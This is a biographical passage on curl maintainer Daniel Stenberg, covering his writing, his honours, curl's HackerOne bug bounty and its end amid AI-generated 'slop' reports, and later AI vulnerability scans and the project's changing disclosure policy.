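Stenberg records most of this on his blog at daniel.haxx.se. For each release, he writes a post that lists the number of days since the previous release, the bug fixes, the commits and the new contributors. He also writes about protocols, awards, talks and his own mistakes, and he answers readers in the comments.

Some posts reproduce the strange emails Stenberg gets from people who have found his name in a product. The most alarming came from a man who signed himself Al and threatened to slaughter him. Al blamed Stenberg's code for the loss of his family, his home and six years of work. "You built a formula 1 race car and tossed the keys to kids," he wrote in one message. Al sent two more emails nine hours after the post appeared, and Stenberg added them to it.

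The weekly letters began as reports to his colleagues at wolfSSL. He worked alone in Sweden, and writing to them every Friday eased what he called a "feeling of working in complete solitude". Since most of his work was already public, he let anyone read the letters, leaving out customers' secrets and most company names. They are a good source for what he was doing in a given week, but they have gaps. In his letter of 14 November 2026, he admitted that they had not been weekly lately because he had put the work ahead of writing about it.

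His main book is *Everything curl*, the project's manual, which he began in 2015 and which is free to read online in English. He reports in *Everything curl in Chinese* (2020) that by October 2020 the English edition ran to 72,798 words and a publisher had brought out a printed Chinese translation. He has also written two shorter books, *http2 explained* and *HTTP/3 explained*, about newer versions of HTTP, the web's main protocol. By then, volunteers and others had translated the first into twelve languages and the second into ten.

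### Honours in 2025

Stenberg received the European Open Source Achievement Award in Brussels on 30 January 2025. The award came from an EU-funded project whose partners included research centres and open source associations, according to TECNALIA's *Launch of the new European Open Source Academy* (2025). This was the awards' first year, so they did not yet have the standing of the Polhem Prize, which he had won in 2017. In a letter that Stenberg reprints in *European Open Source Achievement Award* (2025), the organisers praised curl's "tremendous impact" and his commitment to maintaining software and sharing knowledge.

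The same letter invited him to serve for two years as president of the new European Open Source Academy. He accepted, but limited the role to a few hours a month so it would not take him away from curl. The academy's members help choose later winners. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, won the main prize at the second ceremony, in January 2026. "We want this to feel like the open source version of the Nobel Prize," Stenberg said in the academy's press release, *Brussels stages ‘Nobel Prize for open source’ as Europe honours digital pioneers* (2026).

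Later in 2025, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) gave him its gold medal for "outstanding contributions to software development". Marcus Wallenberg, the academy's chair, presented it at Stockholm City Hall before around 700 guests (IVA, 2025). Mats Danielsson and Helena Hedblom also received gold medals that evening. In its profile of Stenberg, IVA credits curl with a part in communication with instruments on the Moon and Mars. The confirmation he got in 2021 covered only the Mars helicopter mission.

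## The HackerOne bug bounty and what followed, 2019 to 2026

In 2025, the year Stenberg received honours in Brussels and Stockholm, curl's bug bounty was failing. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, and report them privately so that the developers can fix them first. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl had made "a few half-baked previous takes" before it opened its first real programme in April 2019. The programme ran on HackerOne, a commercial platform that handles such reports for many companies and projects and did not charge curl.

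The first rewards were only a few hundred dollars each. The money came from donations to curl, and Stenberg did not know how many people would claim it. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open source software, later took over the payments. By late 2024, people who reported flaws received roughly $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high.

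curl received 20% of the Internet Bug Bounty's money for each flaw, while its own security team still decided which reports were valid and how serious they were. The team therefore had a small financial reason to confirm reports. It confirmed only about 15% of them as vulnerabilities, so the money doesn't seem to have swayed it.

### From report to published vulnerability

Stenberg (2025) describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how the security team handled reports while the bounty was running. Each report began as a private message on HackerOne that only the reporter and the team's seven members could read. Someone usually answered within an hour. Team members then studied the code, tried to reproduce the problem and questioned the reporter, which could take days. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

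If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and worked out a fix. The developers added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code straight away, without saying that they were security fixes. They held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before the next release.

The team also wrote an advisory explaining the flaw, which versions had it and which commit had introduced it. They gave the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. About a week before the release, they warned the makers of open source operating systems. On release day, they published the advisory, the fixed version of curl and the whole HackerOne conversation. The reporter could claim the bounty only after that.

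By the start of January 2024 the programme had brought in 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities, and two thirds of the reports described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. Later that year Stenberg counted $84,260 in rewards to 27 people. Harry Sintonen had earned $29,620 for 25 reports, and the top five earners had received more than two thirds of the money. Only three of the flaws were high severity, and none was critical. Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success".

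By the time it ended, the bounty had paid out a little over 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, a low price for almost seven years of searching by skilled people. The time the team spent on the other reports was a greater burden than the money.

### An overflow that did not exist

In the early years, the team could usually reject bad reports in minutes. People ran a scanner over the code and sent in the output, hoping for a reward.

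The report that Stenberg received on the morning of 28 December 2023 was harder to reject because it was in good English, included a proposed fix, and came from a sender with a decent reputation on HackerOne. The sender claimed to have found a buffer overflow, a memory error that C allows, in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way messages. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg recalls reading the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow. He asked the sender more than once where it was, but the answers contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He saw several signs that a large language model had written the replies, but he could not be certain.

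This was an early example of what Stenberg came to call AI slop, reports produced with AI whose claims are false or invented. He wrote that "better crap is worse" because a polished report takes longer to disprove. In *Death by a thousand slops*, from July 2025, he estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. The project had received eight reports in the previous week, which would take at least twelve hours by his estimate. Some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

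The team confirmed more than 15% of reports before 2025 but fewer than 5% in 2025. Obvious AI slop made up about a fifth of that year's submissions as of July, too little to explain the fall, since excluding it would have raised the confirmed share to only about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled the people behind many other bad reports, but less visibly. He also thought that earlier researchers might already have found the easy flaws.

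HackerOne lowered the reputation of people who sent invalid reports, but those people could open new accounts. Stenberg was also tired of reporters who argued at length that a trivial problem was critical and never offered to help fix it.

### The end of the rewards

On 14 January 2026, Stenberg used curl's public code repository to propose ending the bounty, so the press learned of it well before he announced it on his blog on 26 January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes him on a week that began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. The project had already received twenty reports that year.

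curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January. The project left HackerOne and asked people to report vulnerabilities through GitHub. Stenberg promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent in AI slop. He rejected many people's suggestion to charge a small fee for each report instead, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

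The move to GitHub lasted a month. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls it a mistake. GitHub sent the full text of each report by email, which risked leaking a flaw before there was a fix. The team could not publish the reports it rejected, label them as slop or exchange notes hidden from the reporter. From 1 March HackerOne was again the official place to report a vulnerability in curl, but without rewards.

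### Whether money drew the slop

Stenberg suspected that the reward was "a big part of the explanation". The number of reports dropped after it ended. Only eight arrived during the month on GitHub, and one was a real vulnerability.

But HackerOne had given Stenberg figures for other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous year, curl's reports had risen sharply while theirs had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly, so money alone can't explain why curl had so much more trouble. Perhaps curl's fame mattered as well, but Stenberg left the reason open.

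Stenberg had changed the reward and the platform at the same time. In his letter of 12 February 2026, he reported that AI slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox, which paid no rewards. In his letter of 27 February, he wrote that reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, as if people had been "just waiting for our Hackerone inbox to open up again". The change of platform probably explains much of the quiet month.

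The tools had also begun improving before the bounty ended. In a letter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg reported that people had used AI to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of that week's six new reports were plainly slop. By spring, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, were also receiving more and better reports, according to the summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). curl's decision to end its bounty cannot have caused the change at those projects.

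Ending the rewards probably deterred some people who were mainly after money, but better tools are the more likely reason the slop disappeared. The volume of reports soon exceeded its highest level under the paid program.

### Good reports, more than one a day

Stenberg dates the change to March 2026, when curl returned to HackerOne. "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good," he wrote in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15 or 16%, about the same as before the slop.

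In mid-May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours on a Swedish national holiday. Stenberg noted in his letter of 18 May that two years earlier, the project had received that many in two months.

A good report takes far more work to handle than a bad one. Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw had entered the code, draft the advisory and discuss all of it with the reporter. AI had made flaws easier to find, but he still had to do most of the other work. In *The pressure*, also from May, Stenberg wrote that this work filled almost all his days. Reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record, with half the release cycle still to go.

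His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. He was worried about his teammates, and thought he might soon have to work less himself. He admitted he was jealous of projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some had then received money to hire full-time engineers. He again asked companies to buy support contracts but did not expect many to do so.

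### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it at first. The Linux Foundation, which could give some open source projects access, offered it to Stenberg. He signed a contract but never got access. Instead, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl for him and sent the results on 6 May.

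The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg found the word amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours' work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with good explanations and hardly any false alarms.

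In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it was meaningfully better than earlier AI tools at finding flaws, though he allowed that it might do better on other software. He called AI analysers in general "significantly better" than any traditional code analyser. They can detect when code does not do what its comment describes or breaks the rules of a protocol. He warned that projects that did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

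Stenberg's verdict on Mythos rests on one scan, run by a person he did not name. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there was less left to find. Even so, the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record. AISLE (2026) took credit for six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. That flaw, at least, must have been in the code when Mythos scanned it. AISLE has an AI security analyser to sell, but its results support Stenberg's view that Mythos was not far ahead of other tools on curl. One scan is too little to show what the model could have found with more attempts.

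### A month off and a new policy

In June, Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The organisation behind the CVE system objected that curl, which assigns its own CVE numbers, had to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. He judged the risk minimal and went ahead. Paying customers still received support. Stenberg thought the closure might push other worried companies to sign up for it, but none did.

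In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg said the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers travelled and worked on features they had neglected. He doubted that attackers had gained anything from the break, but did not yet know. The first new report came half an hour after HackerOne reopened on 3 August, but the backlog he had feared did not appear. By the end of that week, the project had received seven reports, one of them a real vulnerability, according to his letter of 8 August.

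The relief did not last. In October, the curl project released version 8.23.0 ahead of schedule to fix a high-severity vulnerability, the first since October 2023, along with 21 other vulnerabilities. Over the following days, about ten new reports arrived each day. In a letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a week spent mostly on sorting, fixing and dismissing them, and wrote that this onslaught made him decide to change the rules.

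Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that the total work won't shrink, but more people can share it. He had noticed that researchers used AI tools to look for gaps in each new set of security fixes as soon as curl published them. He hoped they would now check the fixes before the release.

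He concedes that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The change is smaller than it sounds, because fixes for minor flaws were already public before each release. But attackers used to have to work out which of the many code changes concerned security, and now the developers label them. Minor flaws can also cause harm. Stenberg's slides for a talk on 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list "vulnerability-chaining", in which an attacker combines several flaws, among the problems ahead. The change is still defensible for a team this overloaded, since a flaw stuck in a private queue also leaves users exposed.

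The team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but the CVE system's appeals process could then let someone else assign CVE numbers to them. Stenberg instead decided to reject more reports about combinations of options that no real application would use. curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to write briefly and in their "own human voice".

### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, Max Dymond of curl's core team signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches important open source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a large early test of the new policy. Stenberg spread the posts on GitHub over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues.

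| Verdict of the curl team | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg judged the findings to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Both judgments are fair, since 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing but only five of them were vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities would probably have been somewhat higher a year earlier, because the team had since become stricter about what it called a vulnerability.

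Users had never run into most of the bugs. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans turned up equally trivial problems.

By then, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in total, and nobody had been paying for reports since January.

### How his view of AI changed

Stenberg's opinion of AI changed with the reports he received, and was always less hostile than his complaints about slop suggested. In January 2024 he was already sure that people could train AI to find security problems, but wrote that "we have yet to find good examples of this". He expected useful tools to appear, and thought they would work much better with even a little human checking.

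By December 2025 he had good examples and was trying out AI reviews of his own code. In *A human in control* (June 2026), he placed himself between programmers who let AI agents add code that nobody has read and people who reject everything connected with AI. He found that AI reviewers often caught a mistake or two after human reviewers could find no more. But he thought human reviews were better overall, and he wanted to keep understanding how curl works.

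In October some opponents of AI were urging him to ignore the slop, meaning any report made with AI. He answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that real slop had practically vanished since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, he wrote, and they were typically accurate. He argued that leaving a real flaw unfixed because of how someone found it would be a "betrayal of our users", and that the support contracts include secure releases, which gave him a commercial reason to fix flaws too.

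He still complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. He also says the tools are bad at judging severity, as are human reporters. In January he said that curl was not having the trouble with AI-written code changes that other projects were. By late October the number of such changes was rising steeply, and some contributors did not seem to understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.
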